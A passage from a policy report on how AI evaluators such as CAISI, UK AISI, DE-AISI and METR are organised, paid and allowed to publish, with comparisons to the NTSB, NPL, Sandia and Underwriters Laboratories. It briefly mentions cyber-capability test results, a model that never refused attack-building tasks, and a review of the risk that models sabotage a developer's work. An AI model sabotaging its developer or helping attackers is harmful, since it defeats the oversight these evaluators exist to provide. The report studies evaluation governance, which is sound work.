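Pralle and colleagues suggest that Germany turn DE-AISI into a GmbH wholly owned by the federal government. German lawyers call this a "formal privatisation", because the state keeps the task and only changes the organisation that carries it out. They model the proposal on SPRIND, a federal company that funds high-risk inventions and has to compete with private investors for people and projects.

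The proposal starts with pay. A federal authority has to follow the collective agreements for public employees, whose ordinary scale ends at roughly €100,000 a year. A company isn't bound by those agreements in the same way. But a company that depends on federal grants is usually subject to the *Besserstellungsverbot*, which forbids federally funded bodies to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Without an exemption, DE-AISI's funding conditions would hold it to the public pay scale even if it were a company.

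SPRIND has an exemption under section 5 of the SPRIND Act of 2023, which lets the company itself decide to pay more where there are compelling reasons. The legislature wanted SPRIND to be able to make a candidate a binding offer quickly, without first asking a ministry. Bitkom, an association of German digital companies, wants a similar arrangement for DE-AISI.

The second part of the proposal concerns the budget. German authorities normally get their money for one year at a time, and much of what they haven't spent by the end of December lapses. This suits AI testing badly. If DE-AISI set aside €5 million for computing to test a model in November, and the developer postponed the launch until February, the institute might lose the money just before needing it, or spend it in December on something less useful.

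Section 3(2) of the SPRIND Act lets SPRIND administer 30 per cent of its annual federal funding itself, so it can carry that share into later years and move it between approved purposes. German proposals for DE-AISI's annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million. With €60 million, the same rule would let DE-AISI administer €18 million itself, easily enough to pay for the delayed test.

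Finally, Pralle and colleagues present the government's powers as sole shareholder, including its right to instruct the director, as a way to keep the company democratically accountable. That is fair, since the company would be spending public money on national security. But a minister could also use that right to order DE-AISI's director to drop an awkward test before a meeting in Washington.

The company's articles could limit such instructions, for example by leaving technical findings to the director. That would protect against a hasty minister more than against a determined government, which could rewrite the articles as sole shareholder. A special act would be harder to change, since the government would need a majority in parliament.

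### Whether the flexibility needs a company

Pralle and colleagues concede that the GmbH form does not guarantee any of these advantages. The advantages depend on the law that sets up the company, its articles of association, its exemption from the pay rule and the share of its budget it can carry over. SPRIND's history supports their point. The government founded it as a GmbH in 2019, but it got its special freedoms only four years later, when parliament passed the act.

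The budget rule doesn't require a company either. Pralle and colleagues mention that Germany has extended the same instrument to research institutions outside the universities. Some of these are companies, but the Max Planck Society, for example, is a registered association.

AISI is the best evidence that a ministry can offer competitive pay. It nearly doubled the base salary of its most senior researchers and hired engineers outside the normal competition while remaining a directorate. Germany might find this harder, because any large allowance would have to fit its collective agreements and budget law. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether an authority under public law could have comparable freedom. The British case at least shows that the obstacle is a set of rules that a government can change.

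A state-owned company still has some advantages. It would remove DE-AISI from the collective agreements in one step, whereas an authority would need an exception to them. It could also hire its own people instead of relying on staff from the BSI and the BNetzA, which might reassure developers who worry about those regulators. A freedom written into an act also lasts longer than one that depends on another official's permission. AISI has its class approvals because the Civil Service Commission was helpful, and a less helpful commission could stop renewing them.

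However, Germany would have to pass the act first. DE-AISI is already working in Berlin, but a law with all the features of the SPRIND Act could take a year or more. Founding the company without the law would be quicker, but the company would then be in the same position as SPRIND was for its first four years, before it had its own act.

The higher pay may also bring little extra access, since good pay did not protect AISI's access in September. But it would help DE-AISI use the models it gets, which is a good enough reason to offer it. The government could start now by paying DE-AISI's first technical staff a special allowance, as AISI does, and see whether the people it wants accept.

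## Freedom to publish

Skilled staff and good access help an evaluator find faults in a model, but they don't guarantee that the findings will be published. The developer usually hears about them anyway, which may be enough to get a fault fixed, but customers, independent researchers and other governments depend on publication. An evaluator may withhold its findings because a superior has ordered it to, officials have classified them, its agreement with the developer forbids publication, or it wants the developer to invite it back.

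| Why a result stays secret | Who decides | Which evaluators it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Order from above | A minister, agency head or state shareholder | Departmental units, and statutory bodies and state-owned companies unless their founding law or articles prevent it |
| Classification | Officials with the power to classify | Government evaluators, and private ones working for a government |
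| Contract clause | The developer | Any evaluator that agrees to one |
| Self-restraint | The evaluator | Any evaluator that relies on the developer's goodwill |

Outsiders often can't tell why an evaluator hasn't published a report. If CAISI publishes nothing about how easily people can misuse an American model, the White House may have stopped the report, the developer may have had a right to object, or CAISI may never have planned to write one.

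### The order to CAISI

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, identifies one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

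The Journal's unnamed sources linked the halt to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not confirm this, and a spokeswoman said only that implementing Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The concern is a good reason to withhold test questions and working attack methods, but a weaker reason to withhold entire reports.

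Rivalry within the government may also have contributed. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Silencing CAISI would have strengthened their control over what the government says about frontier models. The government had already become less open about CAISI in May, when the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

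Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the order's security aims and thought CAISI and the NSA could work together.

The letter asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which left the White House to decide what was possible. The press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), put the request more firmly.

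### Classified results

As Budd pointed out, the NSA's director decides when to share the results of the executive order's classified hacking tests with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore not see everything the government learned about its own model.

The US executive order that has governed classification since 2009 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. It also forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. By contrast, CAISI is a departmental unit, so Cairncross and the other officials could give it an order without showing that its reports met any legal test, and CAISI had no formal way to appeal.

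These rules give a nonprofit an advantage. If METR tests a model under its own agreement with a developer, the government generally can't classify the results, except under the special rules on nuclear weapons. It would also struggle to stop METR from publishing them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. CAISI's staff have no comparable right to publish their work, because the court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

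The government could still pressure METR through the developer. If the developer's contract with METR includes a veto over publication, a White House official who wants METR to stay silent only has to persuade the developer to use the veto.

### What CAISI still published

The halt in CAISI's publishing was only partial. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST's list of CAISI's publications shows that it has published assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) since June. CAISI also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

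CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July (NIST, 2026), little more than five weeks after news of the halt. The 21-page document compares the model with named American ones on hacking, software, science and mathematics. In one test of how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, against 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so it was evidently still getting more than ordinary public access.

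Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated intrusion that UK AISI had used to test GPT-5.5, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, which the assessment doesn't name. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

This assessment was particularly useful because it gave companies a few days' warning that anyone would soon be able to download a model that could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

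The Kimi K3 assessment also shows an advantage of working with another government's evaluator. AISI lists the assessment among its own publications, so an American order to take it down would not have removed it from the British website. But AISI had good reason not to publish a joint result against Washington's wishes, because doing so could have jeopardized future cooperation.

It isn't clear whether officials lifted the halt in July, made exceptions for Chinese models or never meant it to cover them. The last full assessment of an American model on NIST's list is a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 by CAISI's predecessor and the British institute, from December 2024. That was about 18 months before CAISI was ordered to stop publishing in June. The order may have prevented reports that CAISI was about to publish, but it can't explain why none appeared in those 18 months.

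CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, agent security and safeguards, but not propaganda or censorship. In a letter of 13 August, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna cited reports of the change and asked whether CAISI would still test for propaganda and censorship.

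This is odd because the administration, in its AI Action Plan, had told CAISI to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". These tests reveal nothing about building weapons, so the reported reason for the June halt doesn't apply to them. CAISI may have had diplomatic reasons, or it may have dropped the tests to save time. The phrase "as appropriate" left the administration free to do either.

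### White House direction

Cairncross worked in the White House, outside CAISI's formal chain of command. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press, which didn't name the office. ONCD is the obvious candidate, because Cairncross had helped give the June order and there was a plan to move senior CAISI staff to the White House. The president's science office is another, since some of those staff would have reported to its director.

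Informal reporting lines make it hard to find out who stopped a publication. A congressional committee can ask for a copy of an instruction signed by the commerce secretary, but there may be no written record if a White House official says on the phone that a report would be unhelpful this month.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

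The second argument has some merit, because CAISI had little influence within the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took the model offline, but the results had little effect on the decision. Closer ties could get CAISI's warnings to the people who make such decisions. They wouldn't help the public much, though, and officials might become more reluctant to release findings that affected their own decisions.

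Starks (2026) reported in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that by 23 November Cairncross had left, Jay Clayton was acting national cyber director and Kirsten Davies was due to be nominated for the post. A new director could end any remaining restrictions as informally as Cairncross helped impose them, or add new ones.

### AISI and the AI Office

AISI is a departmental unit like CAISI, but it publishes more about leading American models. Its results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview name both models and include details that a developer might have preferred to announce itself. Digital Today reports, for example, that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a task that AISI thought would take a human expert about 12 hours.

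AISI has become more willing to name the models it tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Readers could learn what AI models in general could do, but companies couldn't use the results to choose between products. By 2026, AISI was naming the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as well as American ones.

AISI still doesn't publish everything, or publish it quickly. Its work on open-weight models cites internal tests from 2025 alongside the new results. AISI had been testing frontier models since November 2023, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across those tests. Some delay is reasonable because trends take time to appear, but a months-old result may describe a model that few people still use.

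Other AISI findings reach the public through developers' system cards. These findings come out on launch day, but someone who reads only the card can't tell whether AISI had more serious concerns.

AISI's ministry is responsible for what AISI publishes, so a minister could stop a report, as Cairncross and the other officials did in Washington. Civil-service rules also discourage government bodies from making announcements that could affect the campaign before a general election, so AISI might have to postpone a report for weeks, which a nonprofit wouldn't have to do.

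Despite these limits, AISI published a frank account of its own accident in July. A minister would have had an obvious reason to keep the accident quiet. A departmental unit can therefore publish embarrassing findings when its government allows it, though the next government might not.

The AI Office has published no results from a compelled evaluation, because it doesn't appear to have carried one out. When it does, the Commission will decide whether to publish the results, which Article 92 of the AI Act doesn't require it to do. The Act's confidentiality rule also covers outside experts, so METR would have less freedom to publish work it did for the Commission than work it did for a developer under an agreement with generous publication terms.

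In competition cases, the Commission normally publishes its final decision with business secrets removed. If it does the same for AI models, the public will mostly hear about evaluations that end in a fine or an order. An evaluation that found a worrying ability but no breach of the law might not be published. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where necessary, which fills some of this gap, but they write those summaries themselves.

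### Review clauses in private agreements

A developer can sometimes stop METR from publishing a report, although no government minister can. METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required "review and approval" of the text because OpenAI had given METR sensitive information. METR added that the other reports on its website were not subject to this requirement.

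A developer with only a right to review can point out that a paragraph reveals its training method and ask METR to remove it. A right of approval also lets the developer reject a conclusion it dislikes. There is no sign that OpenAI did so in this case, but the report's readers had no way to check. METR handled this about as well as it could by telling readers about the approval clause, so they could decide how much to trust the report.

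OpenAI asked for the approval clause because METR had learned more than an ordinary tester would. Deeper access may therefore make publishing harder. The embedded assessors who began working inside developers in autumn 2026 will see far more confidential material than METR did in 2025, and developers will want to check their reports closely.

METR and Anthropic tried a different arrangement in October 2025. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted version of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work, and METR published its own review. This works well for sensitive material, because an outsider who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redacted parts matter. The outsider must be free to criticise the redactions, however.

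Later agreements still left gaps. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 partly on a source it couldn't disclose, so nobody else can judge how good that source was. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the work of four private organisations without naming them. Readers therefore can't look up those organisations' other work or ask them whether OpenAI described their results fairly.

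Government evaluators also accept confidentiality terms, but usually in non-binding memoranda. A developer that wants certainty about what will be published might therefore prefer a nonprofit such as METR, which a court could order to keep information confidential.

Evidence of self-restraint is harder to find, because an evaluator that softens its wording to protect its access is unlikely to say so. All the voluntary evaluators have a reason to do this, but some have published criticism that developers would not have welcomed. OpenAI included Apollo's and AISI's reservations about their tests of Astra in its own system card, so those criticisms, at least, were not serious enough for OpenAI to suppress them.

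Comparing how evaluators write about open-weight and closed models could reveal self-restraint. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, and it reported bluntly that the model never refused to help in ten attack-building tasks. American models appear in the same document mainly for comparison, and their safeguards performed better on biological questions. CAISI may have equally blunt reports on American models that it gives only to the developers. Self-restraint would explain the contrast, but so would confidentiality terms, the June order and the administration's interest in competing with China.

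### Evaluators' own standards

Evaluators can protect themselves by refusing bad terms together. In late 2025, METR, RAND, SecureBio and other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum and issued a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. A developer that wants to advertise an evaluation as independent has a published standard to meet, and a small evaluator can cite it instead of arguing over each clause alone.

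AEF-1 is voluntary, though, so a developer that finds it inconvenient can hire a different evaluator. It would have more effect if customers, insurers or regulators gave less weight to evaluations that don't follow it. The Commission could do this without a new law by asking developers whether their outside testers were free to publish.

A standard can also help when an evaluator accepts a restriction. If every report stated who could edit it, what they removed and whether they could have blocked it, readers would know how to interpret a clause like the one in METR's GPT-5 agreement. This would burden developers very little, since it reveals none of their secrets.

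Government evaluators have worked together mainly on methods. An international network of government institutes has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems, according to NIST. AISI says the network met again in Seoul in July 2026. Common methods make results easier to compare, but only if governments decide to publish them.

### How much should stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for results that would directly help an attacker. If AISI finds a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on biological weapons, it would be reckless to publish it before the developer fixes the fault. Evaluators also need to keep many test questions out of developers' training data.

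Neither reason justifies hiding the overall result. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI kept its biological questions private but reported that the model answered them more often than the American models did. A score can help an attacker choose a model, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it. Delay is easier to justify when a closed model has a fault that the developer hasn't fixed, and the evaluator could publish after the fix.

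Developers may be less candid with an evaluator that is free to publish. Anthropic might have told METR much less about Mythos 5.1 if METR had been free to publish all of it. An evaluator that promised to publish everything would probably learn little beyond what it could find by querying the model. But developers mostly need protection for what they tell the evaluator, and have a weaker claim to secrecy about what it discovers for itself, especially once the public can use the model.

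The harm from secrecy is easy to underestimate because the people affected never learn what they missed. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that it could not have seen in training. That correction is useful to anyone choosing a model. American developers make similar claims about their own products, but CAISI has published no full assessment of them, although it is well placed to check the claims.

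Publication also lets outsiders check the evaluators. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on an attack-building test. Six days earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4 per cent for the same model on the same test. The difference may come from a change in the setup and hardly affects the conclusion, but outsiders could not have noticed it or asked about it if both reports had stayed inside the government.

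Secret government reviews of models also create a problem of trust. A week after officials finalised the White House framework, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asked how the public would know that an approved model had no serious misalignment or loss-of-control risk. It also asked whether a developer could still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had given its approval. If people take such a review as approval but can't see what it covered, the review could make them more confident than the tests justify.

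A reasonable rule would have the evaluator publish its main findings on every released model, withhold attack methods, test questions and the developer's secrets, and say roughly what it has withheld. Under this rule, the June order would have been too broad even if the officials' security concerns were sincere.

### Whether a duty to publish would help

A legislature could require an evaluator to publish a short statement on each model it tested before release, within 30 days of the model's launch. The statement would give the model's name, the time and access the evaluator had, the subjects it tested, its main findings and the reason for any omissions. Such a requirement would make an order like the one in June unlawful, and it could apply to a departmental unit as easily as to a statutory body.

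Whether the duty had any force would depend on its wording. Because the AI Action Plan's wording was "as appropriate", Khanna could complain about little except a change of policy. American courts can order an agency to do what a law specifically requires, but they usually won't tell it how to use its discretion. A requirement to "publish within 30 days" would therefore protect CAISI's findings much better than one to "promote transparency".

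A duty to publish can also fail if ministers control when the work begins. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a statutory duty to publish economic forecasts. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without commissioning a new forecast, so the OBR published none alongside them. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that the OBR could assess major measures on its own initiative if a government announced them without requesting an assessment. An AI evaluator would need the same freedom to choose which models it tests, or a minister could avoid an awkward report by preventing the test.

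Developers that cooperate voluntarily could respond by sharing less, but a short statement with an exception for their secrets seems unlikely to drive many away. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of AISI's findings in their system cards, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before news of the halt. Developers might react worse if the duty covered models they never release, because even the existence of such a model can be a valuable secret.

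The American bills on CAISI have focused mainly on giving it a legal basis and more money. Transformer expects the House bill to help insulate CAISI from political influence, and the bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. A legal basis would make CAISI harder to close, but unless the law also protected publication, an administration could keep the centre open and withhold its reports. Congress would also have to extend the publication duty to any agency that tests frontier models. Otherwise, the White House could leave CAISI free to publish but assign the most important tests to the NSA.

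## What older testing bodies show

Companies in other industries have let outsiders examine their products for more than a century, and those outsiders have worked under most of the legal forms now proposed for AI evaluators. The six American and British bodies below are useful comparisons because some changed their legal form while doing much the same work, and others get access in the same way despite having different forms.

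| Body | Legal form | What it examines | Why it gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | US statutory body | Transport accidents | It can demand evidence |
| National Physical Laboratory | UK state-owned company | Measuring instruments and telecoms equipment | Customers need its measurements |
| Sandia National Laboratories | US government laboratory run by a private company | Nuclear weapons and other technology | The government owns the site and pays for most of the work |
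| Aerospace Corporation | US nonprofit under government contract | Rockets and satellites | The government is the manufacturers' customer |
| Underwriters Laboratories | US nonprofit that controls a listed company | Electrical and other products | Manufacturers need its mark |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | US nonprofit | Cars | It buys them |

### An investigator with legal powers

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it independent in 1975. The U.S. Code's *Subtitle II* (2011) gives it five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three can belong to the same party.

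The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and it can ask a federal court to punish anyone who disobeys a subpoena. These powers come from one section of the statute, not from the board's legal form.

Even a body with subpoena power sometimes has to wait for information. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the US National Transportation Safety Board spent weeks trying to get the names of the workers on Boeing's door team. Boeing supplied them within hours after the board's chair complained to a Senate committee.

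The board also needs companies' voluntary help, because it has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the board invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, to join an investigation as "parties". They send engineers, who report to the board, and they can't send lawyers. The parties check the factual reports for errors but don't take part in the analysis. They may propose their own findings, which the board puts in a public file.

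Only the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, has a right to be a party to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation. The board can expel a party that withholds information or disrupts the investigation, according to the regulations reproduced by FindLaw. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about the 737 MAX 9 panel accident because Boeing had discussed the case with reporters.

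AI developers and evaluators have almost the opposite relationship. OpenAI decided what METR could see of GPT-5 and had to approve METR's report. Under the NTSB's rules, OpenAI could have corrected factual errors and published its objections, but METR would have decided its own conclusions. An evaluator could ask for these terms in an ordinary contract, but without subpoena power it would have few options if the developer refused.

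The party system has a weakness that AI evaluators should avoid copying. AOPA, an American pilots' association, complains in *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* that manufacturers are given access and asked for their views, while pilots and their families rarely are. The equivalent in an investigation of the Hugging Face incident would be to invite OpenAI's engineers and leave out Hugging Face's.

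### What the NTSB may reveal

Congress has written secrecy rules specifically for the board. According to the current text on PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, the board may disclose a company's confidential information in only four situations:

- Another federal agency asks for it for official use.
- A congressional committee responsible for the subject asks for it.
- A court orders disclosure in a way that keeps the information confidential.
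- The public needs it to protect health and safety.

In the last case, the board must first let the company comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. Congress extended these rules in 2024 beyond trade secrets to other confidential information, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. CAISI has no comparable law defining when a danger to the public outweighs a developer's interest in secrecy.

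Another of the board's rules would suit AI less well. Its regulations, in the version on CustomsMobile, let it share one party's confidential information with the other parties, though it must protect the information as far as it can. An engine maker and an aircraft maker usually sell different things, but Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors. If both were parties to an investigation, each might learn how the other trains its models.

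The board's conclusions also have unusual protection in court. The statute, published by GovInfo, bars the use of any part of a board accident report in a suit for damages over that accident. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* notes that courts may still admit the factual parts of a report, but not the board's view of the probable cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a judge's decision to exclude a report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

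This rule lets the board state a cause without deciding who pays. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence. AISI had no such protection when it published its admissions about the July accident. Parliament could protect accident reports in this way without changing AISI's legal form, and other evaluators might then be more willing to publish equally frank ones.

Most of the board's openness also comes from specific legal duties. It has to make most of its records available on request. Other agencies can't require it to get their approval for its testimony to Congress, and it must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. It would therefore be hard for an administration to silence the board or cut its funding quietly.

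The NTSB's form does explain one of its practices, debating its final reports in public. A US open-government law generally requires agencies to deliberate in public if they are led by several members, most of them appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The law doesn't apply to CAISI, which has a single head and belongs to a department that also has one.

### What independence was worth

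The statute allows the president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in a short email that gave no reason. It dismissed another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings, according to *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026). Inman denied the accusations.

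The Supreme Court then removed most of such officials' remaining legal protection. It ruled on 29 June 2026 that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court left the ruling's exact reach open but had almost certainly ended similar protections at other agencies.

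On 31 October a federal judge applied the ruling to the NTSB and dismissed Brown's case. The judge held that board members wield executive power, so Congress can't shield them from the president, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The board writes no safety rules and can't order a company to follow its recommendations. If its members count as executive officials, the head of a statutory CAISI probably would too, even if CAISI only tested models.

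Dismissals can also stop a board from working. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the board would be down to three members unless someone filled a seat by 2 October. The board needs at least three to take decisions, so after that a single dismissal could have prevented it from adopting any report.

These rulings left in place the board's subpoena power, secrecy rules and protection from damages suits. For an American evaluator, legal duties and powers now look like a better safeguard than protecting its leaders from dismissal. British and German legislators can still offer both, because the US Constitution does not bind them.

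### A state-owned company that used to be a contractor's

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains Britain's measurement standards. A manufacturer of pressure gauges can pay NPL to compare a gauge with the national standard and certify how accurate it is. The manufacturer's customers want the certificate, so NPL doesn't need the power to demand the gauge.

The British government owned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), but NPL Management Ltd ran it under contract. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1996) describes the company as a wholly owned subsidiary of Serco, an outsourcing firm. The government commissioned work from NPL Management much as it bought research elsewhere.

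In November 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, decided not to renew the contract, which Serco had held since 1995. Times Higher Education's *Minister eyes postgraduate plan for national lab* (2012) quotes the explanation that the site offered opportunities "difficult to realise under an extension". The government wanted academic partners and more postgraduate research. Willetts (2014) announced that the government had chosen the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey, and said their proposal would best strengthen both fundamental research and work with business.

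Serco kept running the laboratory in the meantime, under a contract extension of up to a year from April 2014. Serco's *National Physical Laboratory contract extension* (2014) describes the extension as an aid to the transition. The government took over NPL Management Ltd in January 2015.

Ministers wanted a different research strategy, and a fixed-term contract gives the contractor little reason to invest in work with long-term benefits. They don't seem to have acted because customers mistrusted Serco with their secrets. The government also let the contract to manage its National Nuclear Laboratory lapse in 2013, while thanking the contractors for making the laboratory commercially viable (*Management contract to run the National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL)*). So it could want direct control even when it was satisfied with a contractor's performance.

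NPL's legal form hardly changed in 2015, as the same private-law company continued to employ the staff and sign the contracts. But the company's shares changed hands, so its profits no longer belonged to Serco, ministers gained a shareholder's influence, and freedom-of-information law now covered the company directly.

Liability and staffing changed less. NPL's liability to customers for a faulty measurement still depends mostly on its contracts with them. Its scientists left the civil service when Serco took over in 1995 and didn't rejoin it when the state bought the company back. NPL can set its own pay, although a government that owns and partly funds a company can limit this, as Germany's can at SPRIND. NPL publishes much of its research but gives each calibration certificate to the customer who paid for it.

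NPL now also does work closer to AI evaluation. The government chose it to run the UK Telecoms Lab, which tests the security of equipment for phone networks. In a 2025 notice on Find a Tender, its procurement site, the government justified giving NPL the work without a competition partly on the grounds that NPL is "a public corporation that offers neutrality". Of these cases, this one best supports a state-owned evaluator, because telecoms suppliers, like AI developers, have valuable secrets that competitors would like to know.

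The NPL example is still fairly weak support. The government had to explain why no other company could do the job, which gave it a reason to stress NPL's special qualities. According to the notice, other public bodies had some of the same qualities but lacked the right remit and expertise. NPL is neutral in the sense that it has no stake in any supplier, but neither does a directorate such as AISI. British law also gives ministers and the telecoms regulator power over network operators, which makes it easier to get suppliers to cooperate. It puts no similar pressure on AI developers.

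### Laboratories that work under contract

The US government pays for several dozen research centres that it doesn't staff itself. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, which designs and tests parts of nuclear weapons on government-owned sites. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, checks rockets and satellites for the US Space Force. The two operators have different legal forms but the same special status under federal procurement rules, which gives them more access to suppliers' confidential data than ordinary contractors get.

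In return, the centres must avoid conflicts of interest, open their affairs to the agency that sponsors them and not use what they learn to compete with private companies. An engineer at the Aerospace Corporation may see test results from two rival rocket makers, but the corporation can't use them to bid for a contract to build a third rocket.

The US Air Force helped found the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation in 1960, largely because other companies objected to the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge supervising its missile programme. Ramo-Wooldridge had held that role in the 1950s and could see other contractors' work from the inside. A ban on making missile hardware was meant to prevent unfair competition, but it did not satisfy them, particularly after the firm merged with a manufacturer in 1958. A congressional committee recommended handing the work to a nonprofit.

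In this case legal form did affect access. Contractors were uneasy about showing their designs to a company whose owners might profit from them, and a promise not to compete did not end their concern. A developer might have the same concern about an evaluator whose investors also own shares in a rival. METR has no owners, which gives it some advantage over a for-profit company such as Apollo. A ministry or a state-owned company would have the same advantage.

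Sandia shows that strict rules can sometimes be enough even with a commercial owner. Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs the laboratory, sells aerospace and electronic equipment, so other manufacturers have a reason to worry about what the subsidiary learns. Yet companies do work with Sandia, including the tyre maker Goodyear, which has developed computer models with it since the 1990s, even as the laboratory's operator has changed. Congress opened CRADAs to contractor-run laboratories in 1989, so the secrecy protection described earlier for federal laboratories is also available at Sandia.

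The centres' staff are private employees, so federal pay scales don't apply to them, though the sponsoring agency decides how much of their pay it will reimburse. This could interest CAISI, which can't pay above the federal ceiling. NIST has used the arrangement before, choosing the nonprofit MITRE in 2014 to run a cybersecurity research centre. If it had the money, NIST could try something similar for AI testing without waiting for Congress to change CAISI's legal form.

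The Price-Anderson Act makes the Department of Energy cover its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, up to a limit of many billions of dollars. A small company could not otherwise afford that liability. The act covers only nuclear accidents, so a company testing AI models for the government would need Congress to pass a similar law to cover dangerous tests.

Publication is the weak point of this arrangement. The sponsoring agency receives the results and usually controls their release, and much of the work is classified. If CAISI's tests moved to a contract laboratory, the staff might be better paid and developers' secrets very well protected, but the White House could still block the reports by instructing the sponsoring agency.

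### A tester that manufacturers pay

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when insurers were worried about fires caused by electrical equipment. A manufacturer sends UL a product and pays for the test. If the product meets the relevant safety standard, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on it. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that later units match the tested one.

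UL's access comes from its market position. Many retailers, insurers and local building inspectors expect a mark from a recognised laboratory, so a manufacturer without one has trouble selling. US workplace-safety rules also require such approval for some equipment, but any government-recognised laboratory can give it, so UL has competitors.

UL moved its testing business from a nonprofit into a for-profit company in 2012. That company, UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The share sale raised about $950 million for its nonprofit parent, which kept control. Manufacturers continued to submit products throughout these changes because they still needed the UL mark.

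Outside shareholders may press UL Solutions to win more customers, and leniency attracts manufacturers with bad products. But the nonprofit also depended mainly on manufacturers' fees, so the temptation to be lenient existed before 2012. Government recognition, competition over reputation and the factory visits limit it somewhat. Apollo's change of form raises the same worry, and for Apollo, too, the identity of its customers matters more than the terms of its charter.

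UL's contract with the manufacturer keeps designs and test results confidential. The contract can also limit what UL owes the manufacturer if a test goes wrong, but it can't stop an injured third party from suing, as certifiers in other industries have found. Because UL earns fees, it can pay engineers as much as other private employers do.

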